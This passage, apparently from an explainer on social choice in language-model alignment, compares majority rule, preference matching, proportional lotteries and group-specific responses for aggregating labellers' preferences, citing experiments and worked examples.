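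Kim and colleagues also offer a compromise that multiplies each u(y) by exp(t × u(y)) before scaling the probabilities. A larger t shifts probability towards responses with higher limits, and as t grows, a Condorcet winner's probability approaches 1. They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and NLHF won about 78% and 77% of comparisons with a film drawn at random, but gave no probability to some films that people ranked first. With t = 0, the new method won 60%, but the worst-served film got 49% of its share on average. Increasing t raised the win rate to 78% but lowered the worst-served film's figure to zero.

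The results for language models are less clear. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on simulated preferences from two groups with shares of 80% and 20%. When the groups differed in preferred style, the worse-served group got about 50% of its share, compared with 38% under DPO. When they differed in expertise, it got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO. Another language model classified the responses, and the researchers think its errors partly obscured the effect of t.

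Another argument for proportional methods is that they limit what a group can gain by lying. In one example, three groups of almost equal size have different favourites, and each is evenly divided about the other two responses. The first group is very slightly the largest, so the margin game always picks its favourite. If everyone in the third group claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first group's, the majorities form a cycle, and the third group's favourite can get nearly all the probability. Under population-proportional alignment, a group with a share w of the population cannot push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is two-thirds when w is one-third.

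### Different responses for different groups

A developer who knows something about each user can give different users different lotteries. In the 60/40 example, a model that could distinguish the two groups would satisfy everyone, compared with 60% of users under majority rule and 52% under preference matching.

Brodkey and colleagues extend NLHF to users who belong to several overlapping groups, such as beginners and people who like short answers. For each group, their method achieves the same worst-case distortion bound as NLHF does for the whole population, measured against the best single lottery for that group. It needs one comparison per person and a record of that person's groups. The number of comparisons needed rises only slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so serving small minorities well still takes many comparisons.

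One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, turned into one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Results for a language model's responses could differ. If the known facts about users don't predict their preferences, grouping users by those facts gives a worst-case bound no better than that of a single lottery.

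### The case for following the majority

The main defence of majority rule is that it doesn't require anyone to compare the strength of different people's preferences. In the first example, suppose the 49 labellers use larger numbers for the same feelings. If we divide their figures by ten to correct for this, the total benefit is 31.1 for y and 29.9 for y', so y becomes the better choice, while the vote remains 51 to 49. May's theorem, which singles out majority rule for choices between two options, likewise uses only the direction of each person's preference.

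Gölz and colleagues need a common scale for their results, so they assume that κ is the same for everyone. Under this assumption, inconsistent choices indicate weak preferences, but a labeller may also be inconsistent because they are tired or careless. With κ = 10, someone who picks y 60% of the time appears to gain only 0.04 more from y than from the other response, even if they care a great deal but read the responses badly. Asking labellers for scores instead gives them a reason to exaggerate if they know that strong preferences count for more.

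This is a good reason to distrust precise totals, but a rough comparison may still be enough. In the first example, y' remains the better choice unless the 49 overstate their benefits relative to the 51 by a factor of more than about 7.7. When one response would seriously harm some people and the other is only less pleasant for the rest, a developer doesn't need an exact scale to see that a narrow majority should not decide.

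The argument for proportional shares is weakest for questions of fact. Suppose each labeller independently recognises the correct answer 60% of the time. Preference matching would make the model give the correct answer 60% of the time, however many labellers the developer hired. The majority of a panel of 67 would be right about 95% of the time. The labellers who choose the wrong answer gain nothing when the model repeats their mistake.

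Many prompts involve both facts and tastes. For example, labellers may disagree about both the dose and the tone of a medical answer. A developer could vary the tone to suit different people while keeping the dose correct, but would have to ask labellers about the two separately, because a vote between whole responses combines them.
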